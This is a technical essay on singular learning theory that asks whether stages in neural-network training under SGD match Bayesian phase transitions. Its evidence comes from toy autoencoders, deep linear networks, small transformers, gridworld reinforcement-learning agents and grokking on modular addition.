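The main training runs of Chen and colleagues used 1,000 samples in batches of 20 and lasted 4,500 epochs, or 225,000 steps. The sample size $n$ was 1,000 throughout, even though each run used every sample 4,500 times. At that size, the working formula gives the hexagon almost all the posterior mass, yet the runs lingered at squares and pentagons.

When every batch contains new data, the number of samples used so far is a more natural candidate for $n$. Murfet told Filan that one might therefore expect similar stages in the two processes, but that nobody has rigorously justified this inference. One difficulty is that, when steps are small, halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps, and hence of samples, before a given transition, but doesn't change the Bayesian critical sample size.

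We can therefore compare which phases the two processes connect, and in what order, but we would need an additional theory to convert a training step into a sample size.

### Reasons to expect a link

The critical points of the loss matter in both processes. Singular learning theory associates the phases of the posterior with singularities of the loss, and the critical points of a function also shape the paths that descend it. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why the same polygons appear in the posterior and on training plateaus. This makes it plausible that the two processes share a set of phases, but it doesn't determine which phases either process will move between.

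A second argument treats SGD as an approximate sampler. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, review the conditions under which this works. If the gradient noise is Gaussian, has the same strength everywhere and in every direction, and the loss is non-degenerate, SGD eventually samples from a distribution of the form

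$$p(w)\propto\exp\left(-\frac{2b}{\eta\sigma^2}L(w)\right).$$

Here $b$ is the batch size, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single sample's gradient in each direction. This is a tempered posterior with a flat prior and an effective sample size $n\beta$ of $2b/(\eta\sigma^2)$. Levine mentions a related result by Khan and Rue, who derive SGD and many other optimisers as approximations of one Bayesian update rule.

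*Almost Bayesian* (2025) models long runs of SGD on degenerate losses as diffusion through a porous medium whose geometry depends on the learning coefficient, and reports experiments that support the model. If the model is right, the learning coefficient affects how SGD moves even when SGD doesn't sample the posterior exactly.

The sampling argument is incomplete even under ideal conditions, because the effective sample size $2b/(\eta\sigma^2)$ does not depend on the number of steps. With a constant learning rate and batch size, an ideal sampler approaches one fixed distribution rather than passing through the posteriors for 100, 200 and 300 samples in turn. A run that starts at a simple solution and later reaches a complex one is still approaching that distribution. To imitate a growing data set, the experimenter would have to lower the learning rate or enlarge the batch slowly enough for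 the sampler to stay close to the changing distribution.

### Reasons to doubt it

A loss barrier can keep a training run in a phase with a negligible share of the posterior. A sampler with effective sample size $n\beta$ needs a time of order $e^{n\beta h}$ to cross a barrier that raises the loss by $h$. With $b=20$, $\eta=0.005$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the effective sample size is 8,000, and crossing a barrier of only 0.005 takes a time of order $e^{40}$, much longer than a training run lasts.

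Whether a network learns in stages also depends on its initial weights. Deep linear networks do so when the initial weights are small, but with large initial weights, a wide network can start close to a global minimum and never visit the intermediate plateaus. When Filan asked how the theory could account for this, Murfet speculated that the initialisation might enter through the constant term of the free energy, but said he had not thought about the question before.

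The noise in SGD also doesn't behave like thermal noise, which is random motion at a single temperature. Corlouer and colleagues derive the form of SGD noise in deep linear networks, assuming among other things that the layers stay balanced and aligned with the target. If the labels contain no noise, the gradient noise vanishes once the network has learned a component of the target. The long-run distribution of that component then collapses to a point, whereas a posterior on finite data always has some width.

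With label noise, the distribution looks more like a posterior, but different components have different temperatures. For a two-layer network and label noise of variance $\sigma_q^2$, the variance of a learned component of size $s$ is about $\eta\sigma_q^2s/b$ under the formula of Corlouer and colleagues, and about $\sigma_q^2/n$ under the Bayesian posterior on $n$ samples. The two match when $n=b/(\eta s)$, which at the settings above is 1,000 for $s=4$ and 4,000 for $s=1$, so no single sample size fits both components. Corlouer and colleagues also suspect that the distribution collapses to a point in the long run even with label noise.

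In their experiments, SGD learned the components in the same order as gradient descent without noise, only more slowly. Since gradient descent does not sample, sampling can't cause the stages in these networks. However, they cite work in which noise makes a difference, including a result that noise favours sparser solutions in a simpler kind of linear network.

The order can also change with the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses spectral gradient descent, an idealised form of the optimiser Muon that equalises the strength of an update across its directions. On deep linear networks, spectral gradient descent learns faster than gradient descent but loses the bias towards simple solutions. The data, the loss and the posterior are the same for both optimisers, so the posterior alone can't explain why only gradient descent learns in stages.

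### What training did in the polygon model

Chen and colleagues ran two sets of experiments on the six-input autoencoder. In the first, they started each run at a square with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to its parameters. They chose this start so that runs would pass through high-loss solutions, where transitions are easier to see. An appendix shows seven runs besides the one in the main text and describes them as all the runs from 30 random seeds that had a transition, so most seeds produced none.

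In the second set, they started 400 runs at samples from the posterior for $n=100$ and trained each for 5,000 epochs. The plateaus were again at the losses of the known polygons.

In both sets, plateaus with lower loss had higher estimated LLCs, a pattern called opposing staircases. In the first set, the estimate rose at every transition. Chen and colleagues estimated the LLC every 30 epochs and smoothed the curve over six estimates, so their plots can't show exactly when it rose relative to the drop in loss.

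This pattern supports the hypothesis less than it seems to. The 18 known families of solutions form 153 pairs. By the exact losses and estimated LLCs that Chen and colleagues report, the solution with the lower loss has the higher LLC in 151 of these pairs. One exception is a pair of very degenerate squares whose LLC estimates differ by much less than their errors. The other is the $5^+$-gon and the hexagon, whose exact LLCs are equal. An optimiser that jumped at random to any known solution with lower loss would therefore almost always produce opposing staircases. The experiments show that the landscape has this shape and that SGD visits its critical points, but they hardly test whether SGD prefers transitions with Bayesian antecedents.

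The starting points also leave little opportunity to observe a transition from a complex solution to a simpler one. A square is simple compared with a pentagon or hexagon, and the posterior at $n=100$ favors simple phases.

Chen and colleagues looked for the antecedents by putting the losses, coefficients and prior terms into the working formula and checking whether the free energy curves crossed. They did not sample the posterior for these transitions. The next table compares the main cases. The $4^+$-gon is a square with one unused input whose bias is positive.

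| Transition | Seen in training | Crossing from the formula | Seen in posterior samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4^+$-gon to pentagon | Yes | About 380 | Not clearly, since phase labels are unreliable there |
| Pentagon to $5^+$-gon | Yes | About 1,594 | No, since both phases have negligible mass |
| Pentagon to hexagon | No | 601 | Yes, between 600 and 700 |
| Two transitions between degenerate squares | Yes | About 14 and 23 | Not tested |

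The prediction for the first row depends on $\Delta\lambda$, which is uncertain. Chen and colleagues take $\Delta\lambda=2$, but their estimate of $\lambda$ for the $4^+$-gon is 5.8 and the exact value for the pentagon is 7. These values would give $\Delta\lambda=1.2$, and the crossing would still exist but move to about 237.

They call the two cases in the last row inconclusive. In one of them, the estimated LLC rises from 1.9 to 2.1, but the estimates have standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.0, so the sign of the change is unknown. The crossings, calculated here from their figures, occur at sample sizes too small for the large-$n$ formula to mean much.

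No transition in the table was both seen in training and confirmed by sampling. Chen and colleagues suggest that training may switch from the pentagon to the hexagon with a low probability at each step. The pentagon's structure suggests a stronger obstacle than low probability. If the sixth input's vector is zero and its bias is negative, its output is zero for every sample, and so are the gradients of its three parameters. Neither the gradient nor the noise of plain SGD can then move these parameters, however long the run lasts. A run can leave such a pentagon only if something else moves them, such as weight decay or added noise, or if the sixth output was not zero for every sample when the run arrived. The sampler can move them because it moves freely in flat directions.

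### Plateaus at saddle points

Many training plateaus lie near saddle points, where the LLC is undefined. The set of nearby parameters whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the saddle's includes all those with lower loss than the saddle, so its volume doesn't shrink to zero with $\varepsilon$ and has no scaling exponent to define the LLC. Elliott and colleagues state the hypothesis in terms of regions around local minima, which excludes these plateaus.

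In deep linear networks, that excludes every plateau before the last. According to the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), every local minimum of their loss is a global minimum and every other critical point is a saddle, so the earlier plateaus all lie near saddles.

As Levine recounts, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the training of these networks exactly for a suitable initialisation. The target matrix splits into components, one for each of its singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. In a two-layer network with balanced weights, the learned strength $a$ of a component with singular value $s$ follows

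$$\tau\,\dot a=2a(s-a),$$

where $\tau$ sets the unit of time. Starting from a small value $a_0$, the strength grows exponentially at first and then levels off at $s$. It reaches half of $s$ at

$$t=\frac{\tau}{2s}\log\left(\frac s{a_0}-1\right).$$

The network learns components with larger singular values first. If it learns them at times that are far enough apart, the loss falls in steps, and the rank of the network's matrix, which is the number of components it has learned, rises by one at each step. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives the time spent near each saddle as proportional to the logarithm of the inverse initial scale, while the time taken to move to the next saddle doesn't grow as the scale shrinks.

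A Bayesian comparison needs a learning coefficient for each plateau, but the best matrix of rank $k$ is a saddle for a network with more than $k$ hidden units. It is a minimum for a network with $k$ hidden units, where its coefficient is well defined, so one workaround is to compare separate networks with 0, 1, 2 and 3 hidden units. For a three-by-three target with distinct singular values, the coefficient is half the dimension of the set of rank-$k$ matrices, or $k(6-k)/2$.

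The following table uses singular values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, inputs and label noise with variance 1, and equal constants. The crossing is the sample size at which each rank overtakes the previous one. The last two columns give the time at which the newest component is half learned, with $\tau=1$.

| Rank | Excess loss | Coefficient | Crossing | Time, $a_0=10^{-3}$ | Time, $a_0=10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
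| 0 | 0.105 | 0 | | | |
| 1 | 0.025 | 2.5 | 158 | 7.5 | 16.1 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 4 | 460 | 13.2 | 30.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.5 | 647 | 23.0 | 57.6 |

In this example, both processes increase the rank one step at a time. The smaller initialisation more than doubles the training times but does not change the crossings, which is another reason not to equate training time with sample size.

Bayesian transitions and training transitions can occur in different orders. If the third singular value is 0.15 instead of 0.1, rank 3 overtakes rank 2 at 244 samples, before rank 2 overtakes rank 1 at 460. The leading model therefore switches directly from rank 1 to rank 3, at 380 samples. Gradient descent from a small enough initialization still pauses at rank 2. Both of its transitions have local antecedents, so the hypothesis literally holds, but the antecedents occur in reverse order. The convexity check described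 earlier would detect this, because the second transition reduces the loss more per unit of complexity than the first.

Comparing separate networks does not answer the original question, which is about regions of one model. Levine lists that question as "Opposing staircases" in a set of open problems dated September 2026. The problem is to find the right local quantity at the saddle where a deep linear network has learned its $k$ largest components, compute it, and prove or refute that it rises as the loss falls.

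Levine's candidate is a two-sided exponent, based on the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the saddle's, above or below. This volume shrinks to zero with $\varepsilon$, but the exponent can never exceed 1 at a saddle. Near the saddle there is a small ball of parameters with higher loss and another with lower loss, and every path between them crosses the band where the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the saddle's. Because the slope of the loss is bounded, the part of the path inside the band has length at least a constant times $\varepsilon$. The volume of the band is therefore at least proportional to $\varepsilon$, whatever the size of the network.

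In the smallest network, $f(x)=abx$ with the loss $\frac12(s-ab)^2$, the candidate exponent falls as the loss falls, which is the wrong direction for a Bayesian transition. Near the saddle at the origin, the loss differs from the saddle's by about $s|ab|$. The two-sided volume, which counts parameters whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the saddle's, above or below, is therefore of order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and the exponent is 1. At the minimum, where $ab=s$, only one direction is constrained, so the exponent is $1/2$.

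For the three-by-three network, the two-sided exponent is 1 at all three saddles, because the loss curves both upward and downward there, and 4.5 at the minimum. The exponent doesn't increase from one saddle to the next, so it cannot produce a rising staircase, and the problem requires a different quantity.

Levine suggests running the estimator of Lau and colleagues along a simulated staircase as a first check. Murfet had already told Filan in 2024 that the estimates jump as expected in deep linear networks, but that his group did not fully understand the coefficients away from the global minimum. At a saddle, what the estimator measures depends on its settings. If the loss curves downward with strength $\kappa$ in some direction, the Gaussian penalty keeps the chain near the saddle only if $\gamma$ exceeds $n\beta\kappa$. With 1,000 samples and $\gamma=1$, this requires $\kappa$ to be below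 0.007. An unlearned component with a singular value of 0.1 has a downward curvature of 0.1, so the chain eventually leaves the saddle and the estimate depends on how long it runs. A rising curve of estimates therefore does not solve Levine's problem by itself.

### A test that could refute the hypothesis

A useful test needs a landscape in which some lower-loss solutions are more complex and others are simpler. The polygon model offers almost no such choice. The test should also use a model small enough that the analyst can calculate free energies accurately.

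1. Fix the prior, the phases and the range of sample sizes before training. Check by sampling that, over this range, the posterior samples in each phase lie close to its solution.
2. Start training from many points, including complex solutions, and record every transition between phases.
3. Compute the smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian at each plateau. If one is clearly negative, the plateau is at a saddle, and the transition has to be set aside until someone finds a suitable coefficient.
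4. For each remaining transition, estimate both local free energies by thermodynamic integration at a series of sample sizes.
5. Look for a sample size at which the later phase overtakes the earlier one.

A single reproducible transition with no crossing in the chosen range would refute the universal form of the hypothesis for that model and prior, provided that the gap between the free energies always exceeds the estimation error. A weaker form would allow exceptions. If 60 independent transitions all had antecedents, the true rate of exceptions would be below about 5%, with 95% confidence. The analyst should also compare the result with the random jumps described above, because finding an antecedent for every transition is uninformative if nearly every possible move to a lower loss has one.

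When a run passes through several phases, a stricter test is to check whether the crossings come in the same order as the training transitions. The example with singular values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.15 is a good place to start, because the rank calculation predicts a mismatch.

Murfet suggested to Filan another comparison, in which training can lead to either of two similar solutions, one simpler and one with lower loss. One could test this by training many networks on data sets of different sizes and counting how many reach each solution. If SGD has the same preference as the posterior, the majority should switch from the simpler solution to the lower-loss one near the predicted critical sample size. Here $n$ is the size of the training set, so the comparison doesn't require converting steps to samples. If the proportions are the same above and below the critical size, SGD is not making the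 Bayesian tradeoff between these two solutions.

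## Measurements in transformers and reinforcement learning agents

Sampling the whole posterior is feasible for the toy autoencoder but not for a transformer or a reinforcement learning agent, so researchers instead estimate the LLC at many checkpoints of a training run and compare the estimates with what the network has learned. They have found opposing staircases, where the loss falls in steps as the LLC rises, in these larger networks as well as in the polygon model. However, the estimator samples only near each checkpoint, so these experiments do not measure posterior occupancy.

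### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues trained two models. The first is a language model with about three million parameters and two layers of attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a text. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a subset of the Pile, a large text collection. The second has about 50,000 parameters. It receives examples from a random linear function with added noise and must predict the function's output for a new point. Using examples in the input to do this is called in-context learning.

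To divide training into stages, they smoothed the curve of LLC estimates and calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time. They placed a boundary wherever the slope was close to zero, without using the loss. Each stage is therefore a period of change between two plateaus in the LLC, and the plateaus are the candidate phases.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed in the network |
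|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common short sequences and starts to use position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | Nothing found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns to predict zero, whatever the examples |
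| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalisation weights shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The shrinkage spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | Nothing found |

An induction head is part of an attention layer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. It relies on previous-token heads, which attend to the token one position back. In the regression model, the best guess without examples is zero because the random functions average to zero.

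The loss falls in all ten stages. The LLC rises in seven of them and falls in LM3, LR3 and LR4. In the regression model, the LLC falls over LR3 and LR4 by about a third of what it gained in LR1 and LR2. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the shrunken normalisation weights make the output insensitive to many other parameters. For LM3 they suggest only that the heads may be interacting. None of these falls matches the standard Bayesian transition, in which the LLC rises.

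Other random seeds gave similar divisions. In the regression model, statistics of the Hessian did not show such clear boundaries. But the team drew the boundaries before looking for structural changes, and with enough measures to choose from, some would match by chance. The match is also loose, since the previous-token heads strengthen during both LM3 and LM4, and the heads that later form the induction circuit begin to work together in LM2. A stricter test would fix the list of measures in advance and compare the LLC boundaries with randomly placed ones.

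The estimates also cannot serve as inputs to the free energy formula. If the constants are equal and each token counts as one sample, the crossing equation puts the Bayesian counterparts of LM2, LM4 and LM5 at 81, 99 and 14 tokens, respectively. These sample sizes are far too small for a large-$n$ formula to describe a model with three million parameters, and they are in the wrong order. One possible reason is that the estimates are much too low, because Hoogland and colleagues stabilized them by holding the sampler strongly near each checkpoint, which removes the contribution of flat directions. Another is that the neglected constants are much larger than the terms in $\lambda$.

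Hoogland and colleagues show that the estimated LLC responds to changes in a network's internal structure, including some that barely affect the loss. They did not measure posterior occupancy or compare the free energies of any two phases, so whether the posterior would shift between the same phases remains untested. They call the evidence "suggestive" and leave establishing a causal connection to future work.

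### Replacing the log likelihood with regret

A reinforcement learning agent has no labelled data and therefore no likelihood. It follows a policy $\pi_w$, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, and collects rewards along a trajectory $\tau$ of states and actions. Its regret $G(w)$ is the gap between the best achievable expected return and the expected return of $\pi_w$, where later rewards count for less. Elliott and colleagues build a posterior from the regret by treating the probability of an outcome as proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$, an established way of relating control to inference:

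$$p(w\mid D_n)\propto e^{-nG_n(w)}\varphi(w).$$

The data $D_n$ are $n$ trajectories, which may come from other policies, such as earlier versions of the agent. The average regret of those trajectories would describe the policies that produced them. To estimate the regret of $\pi_w$ instead, each trajectory gets a weight:

$$G_n(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\rho_i(w)\,g(\tau_i).$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the best expected return from the trajectory's starting state minus the return the trajectory earned. The weight $\rho_i(w)$ is the probability of trajectory $\tau_i$ under $\pi_w$ divided by its probability under the policy that collected it. A trajectory that is twice as likely under $\pi_w$ therefore counts double. The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio, so only the action probabilities are needed.

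Elliott and colleagues prove that the local free energy is then

$$F_n=nG_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n+o_P(\log n),$$

where $w_0$ is a local minimum of the regret and the last term grows more slowly than $\log n$. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ now describes the shape of the regret around $w_0$. With the smaller terms ignored, the crossing equation is the same as before, with regret in place of loss.

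Unlike a log likelihood, a reward has no natural scale. Doubling every reward doubles the regret differences and roughly halves the critical number of trajectories, as doubling the inverse temperature would. A predicted crossing therefore means little unless the analyst can justify the scale.

### What the theorem assumes

The main assumption is that no possible trajectory has a higher return than the best expected return from its starting state, so that $g(\tau)\ge0$. This holds if the environment is deterministic. It fails in a lottery that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, because the best expected return is 1 and a winning trajectory has $g=-1$. Edmund Lau found an error in the original version of this assumption, and Elliott and colleagues have since corrected it.

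The assumption covers optimal policies. At a local minimum with positive regret, the theorem also requires a version of the relatively finite variance condition, which the analyst has to verify separately. So it is again uncertain whether the theorem applies to the simple, inaccurate phases, where every predicted transition starts.

The other, more technical conditions are that the policy depends analytically on the parameters, the parameter space is compact, and the model contains an optimal policy. The proof also requires the policies that collect the data to converge to one that is not optimal.

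The theorem motivates the experiment but does not cover it, because the network does not strictly meet these conditions. The network uses ReLU units, which are not analytic. It also gives every action a positive probability, so it can approach but never reach a policy that makes no wrong moves.

### Opposing staircases in a gridworld

Elliott and colleagues trained a convolutional network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. Reaching the cheese after $T$ steps earned a return of $\gamma^{T-1}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes the cheese was equally likely to be in any cell, and in the rest it was in the top-left corner. They estimated the LLC in 25 runs with $\alpha=0.6$ and $\gamma=0.98$. They chose these settings because most runs then pass through three phases.

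| Phase | Policy | Regret | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, ignoring the grid | 0.51 | 28 | 6 |
| 2b | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 0.37 | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Heads straight for the cheese | 0 | 329 | 85 |

The regrets in the table are calculated here from the rules of the environment. In the experiment, the regret fell and the LLC rose sharply at each transition, producing the opposing staircases that the theory predicts. The LLC also drifted down within phase 3, while the regret stayed nearly constant.

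A plateau in the regret may not be a local minimum. In phase 1, a mouse directly below the cheese moves left half the time, and it then can't return to that column. Making "up" slightly more likely in those states lowers the regret immediately. Phase 1 is therefore a local minimum only if no small change in the weights has this effect. If some small change does, the LLC is undefined there, as it is at the saddles of a deep linear network.

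The figures in the table also allow a rough check of the Bayesian prediction. Moving from phase 1 to phase 2b costs about 700 units of LLC per unit of regret saved, and moving from phase 2b to phase 3 costs about 540. With equal constants, the crossings are:

| Transition | Critical number of trajectories |
|---|---|
| Phase 1 to phase 2b | 6,100 |
| Phase 2b to phase 3 | 4,600 |
| Phase 1 to phase 3 | 5,000 |

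The posterior would therefore shift directly from phase 1 to phase 3 at about 5,000 trajectories, and phase 2b would never dominate. Each training transition has a local antecedent, but the two antecedents occur in the reverse order of the training transitions.

The predicted sizes are also far too small. The most direct comparison, which Elliott and colleagues suggest, counts every trajectory used so far as data. Each gradient step used 9,600 environments in parallel, so all three crossings would occur within the first step. In training, the agent took about 990 steps, or 9.5 million trajectories, to move from phase 1 to phase 2b. Dividing the regret by roughly 840 would make the predicted size for this crossing match training, but it would not change the order of the crossings.

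The reversed order is not firmly established. If the true LLC of phase 2b were 110 instead of 126, the order would no longer be reversed, and systematic errors of that size are plausible for this estimator. Unequal constants could have the same effect. Elliott and colleagues found that the ratio of LLC gained to regret saved differs between the two transitions, with $p\approx10^{-4}$ across 23 runs, and used this to show that the LLC is not simply a linear function of the regret. But a test across runs can't detect an error that all the estimates share.

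Phase 2b is optional, since with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha$ at 0.6 or 0.7, no run visited it and the agents went directly from phase 1 to phase 3. Comparing these settings with those at $\gamma=0.98$ would be a good test of the Bayesian account, because the regrets can be calculated exactly in both. It would need LLC estimates for both and a way to compare the constants.

### Why the LLC can change when regret does not

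Elliott and colleagues also estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the top-left corner. Phases 2b and 3 both have zero regret on these episodes, but the estimate often jumped or changed slope when the agent moved from phase 2b to phase 3.

This is possible because regret depends only on how the policy behaves at the current parameters, whereas the LLC also depends on how it would behave at nearby ones. To learn to find cheese elsewhere on the grid, the network has to reorganise weights that it also uses when the cheese is in the corner. It performs the same on the corner episodes afterwards, but different changes to the weights would now harm that performance. Similarly, two Turing machines with identical outputs can have different learning coefficients.

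The measurement therefore supports reading the LLC as a property of the network's internal structure. Weight size alone can't explain the staircases, because the norm of the weights rose steadily through training. But the corner-only estimates varied much more than the ordinary ones, both within and between runs. Elliott and colleagues suggest that better sampler settings might help.

Neither measurement gives the posterior mass of a phase. Each estimate used five chains of 6,000 steps around one checkpoint and took about five GPU-hours. The results support the prediction that later plateaus have lower regret and higher LLC, but don't show that a posterior over policies would switch between the same plateaus.

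### Changing the starting states

In a follow-up, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) use the same gridworld, change the training distribution and examine the response. A susceptibility measures how much the LLC of one part of the network would change if one starting state became slightly more common. They calculate it from the covariance, over samples near a checkpoint, between the regret when only that part's weights vary and the change in regret caused by the new mix of starting states.

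The LLCs of individual layers fit the agent's behaviour. In phase 1, when the agent ignores the grid, the last two layers account for most of the LLC. From phase 2 onwards, the convolutional layers, which process the image of the grid, account for most of it.

During phase 1, a few starting states had unusually large susceptibilities even though the agent could not earn a reward from them by moving only up and left. In these states, the cheese is on one wall next to the top-left corner, and the mouse is along the other wall. Elliott and colleagues predicted that these states help the agent reach phase 3, and trained new agents without them.

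| Starting states removed | Runs | Reached phase 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 91.4% | 85.7–96.2% |
| Mirror-image states near the opposite corner | 100 | 89.0% | 83–95% |
| States with large susceptibility | 100 | 67.0% | 58–76% |

This effect is substantial, given that only about 20 of the 14,520 possible starting states were missing. It shows that local measurements during one phase can identify data that matter for a later transition.

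The experiment doesn't show that posterior competition is the reason. Moving up and left takes the mouse to the corner, where a single accidental move down or right can reach the cheese. These states may be the easiest place to discover that other directions can lead to the cheese. In the mirror-image states, a single accidental move doesn't reach it, so the control doesn't rule out this explanation. A better control would remove other states that have small susceptibilities but are one accidental move from the cheese.

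### When a training example helps or harms

Lee and colleagues use competition between phases to predict how one training example affects the loss on another. Suppose we give example $i$ slightly more weight in the posterior. The expected loss on example $j$ then changes at a rate of

$$-\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j),$$

where $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ are the two losses and the covariance is taken over the posterior. This is the Bayesian influence of $i$ on $j$. A negative value means that example $i$ helps with example $j$.

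Standard methods assign each pair of examples a single influence for the whole of training. Lee and colleagues predict that influence changes during training, because the covariance within one phase can differ from that within the next, even in sign. The between-phase part of the covariance, described earlier, also becomes large near a crossing. Influence should therefore be able to change sign, and it may peak at a transition.

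One test of this used a two-layer linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual species. In the first stage, the dog example helped the network learn about the sparrow, because both are animals. In the second stage, it hindered this learning, because the network had to tell mammals from birds. Influence peaked as the network began to learn each new distinction.

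Two kinds of retraining supported the measurements. Removing an example for the whole run changed the losses on other examples over time in much the same pattern as its estimated influence. Removing it only for short periods had the largest effect when the period coincided with the peak in its influence. Lee and colleagues report that in language models, the influence between tokens with a structural role, such as delimiters, changes suddenly around known stages of training.

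The retraining is good evidence that the effect of an example depends on when the network sees it. It is weaker evidence for competition between phases, because Lee and colleagues did not measure posterior occupancy here either. They sampled near each checkpoint with a localisation strength of $\gamma=5{,}000$, which alone limits each weight's standard deviation to about 0.014. A sampler kept this close to one solution is unlikely to visit two separate phases, so the measured peaks probably do not come from a posterior split between phases.

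There is a simpler explanation for the peaks. If the localisation dominates the sampling, the covariance is approximately

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)\approx\frac{\nabla\ell_i\cdot\nabla\ell_j}{\gamma}.$$

The dot product of two examples' gradients is positive when a gradient step on one example also lowers the loss on the other, and it is largest when both gradients are large and aligned. The gradients for dog and sparrow point in similar directions while the network is separating animals from plants, then in opposite directions when it moves on to mammals and birds. Gradient descent alone would therefore produce both the change of sign and the peaks in influence. Lee and colleagues also derive the influence in this network from the strength of the components it has learned so far, and their derivation doesn't require two phases to share the posterior.

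The toy autoencoder would allow a direct test of the phase-competition account. An analyst could sample its full posterior at dataset sizes from 400 to 1,000, measure how often the pentagon and the hexagon occur, and use the same posterior samples to calculate the covariance between pairs of data points. If the account is right, the part of the covariance that comes from differences between the two phases should be largest at the dataset size where they occur equally often. The total covariance should peak near that size for the data points on which the phases' losses differ most.

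## Training transitions that lower complexity

The singular model selection principle describes moves to phases with lower loss and higher complexity, but in some training transitions the loss and the estimated LLC fall together. For example, one late stage in the regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues lowered the loss by 0.05 and the estimated LLC by 44. If the constant terms in the two phases' free energies are equal, the new phase has lower free energy at every sample size. For the free energies to cross at 1,000 samples, the constant terms would have to favour the old phase by about 355 units.

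In other transitions the training loss barely changes while the LLC falls. The best-known candidate is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly generalises. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the tradeoff between loss and LLC doesn't cover such transitions, although lower-order terms might.

### When the losses are equal

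Lee and colleagues call the standard Bayesian transition Type-A. In a Type-B transition, the two phases have the same minimum loss, and the new phase has a lower learning coefficient but larger lower-order terms. If those terms are constant, the crossing is at

$$n_c=\exp\left(\frac{\Delta c}{-\Delta\lambda}\right),$$

where both differences are the new phase's value minus the old one's.

For example, let the excess loss be $w^2$ around one solution and $1000w^4$ around another, with the same prior density at both. The quartic phase has the lower learning coefficient (1/4 against 1/2), but it is narrow. Integrating as in the earlier one-parameter example shows that the quadratic phase has more posterior mass below about 914 samples and the quartic phase has more above that. The change is very gradual. The quadratic phase has 76% of the mass at 10 samples and 24% at 100,000.

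The new phase's share rises from 10% to 90% as $n$ grows by a factor of $81^{1/|\Delta\lambda|}$. If the LLC falls by 10, this factor is only 1.6, but the constants must then differ by 69 for the crossing to occur at 1,000 samples.

A Type-B crossing can't by itself explain why a network groks at a particular training step, because the training set is fixed and $n$ doesn't change during the run. The alternative is that the generalising phase already holds more posterior mass and the optimiser reaches it late. This account needs no crossing, but it does need a reason for the delay. According to *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023), Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the generalising solution is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn.

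### Learning coefficients for modular addition

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) studies networks that learn to add two numbers modulo a prime $p$. The input encodes each number as a one-hot vector of length $p$. One layer of $K$ hidden units squares its weighted inputs, and the network has $p$ outputs, one for each possible answer.

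Each hidden unit has $2p$ incoming weights and $p$ outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the function unchanged, so $3p-1$ directions per unit can affect it. If the units are independent and there is no other redundancy, the learning coefficient is

$$\lambda=\frac{K(3p-1)}2.$$

For a network with $d$ inputs and $p$ outputs, the formula is $K(d+p-1)/2$, as long as $K(d+p-1)$ is smaller than the dimension of the space of possible functions.

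For the memorising solution, Cullen and colleagues assume that the hidden weights stay near their random starting values and only the output weights are learned. The coefficient is then $p/2$ times the number of independent hidden features. The next table uses the values from their main experiment, $p=53$ and $K=1{,}024$.

| Solution | Formula for $\lambda$ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, hidden weights frozen | Between $p(2p-1)/2$ and $pK/2$ | 2,783 to 27,136 |
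| Generalising, all units independent | $K(3p-1)/2$ | 80,896 |
| Generalising, only $K_{\text{eff}}$ distinct units | $K_{\text{eff}}(3p-1)/2$ | $79K_{\text{eff}}$ |

Cullen and colleagues interpret grokking as a move from a phase with a higher LLC to one with a lower LLC, but the first two rows give the opposite order. The two calculations count different parameters, as the memorising formula leaves out the hidden weights, which are free to vary in the real network. If the formula counted all the weights, a memorising solution with independent units would have the same coefficient as the generalising one.

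The value of 80,896 is also slightly too high for this task. The network's outputs on all $53^2$ input pairs are 148,877 numbers. If each constrains at most one direction, the coefficient can't exceed about 74,400.

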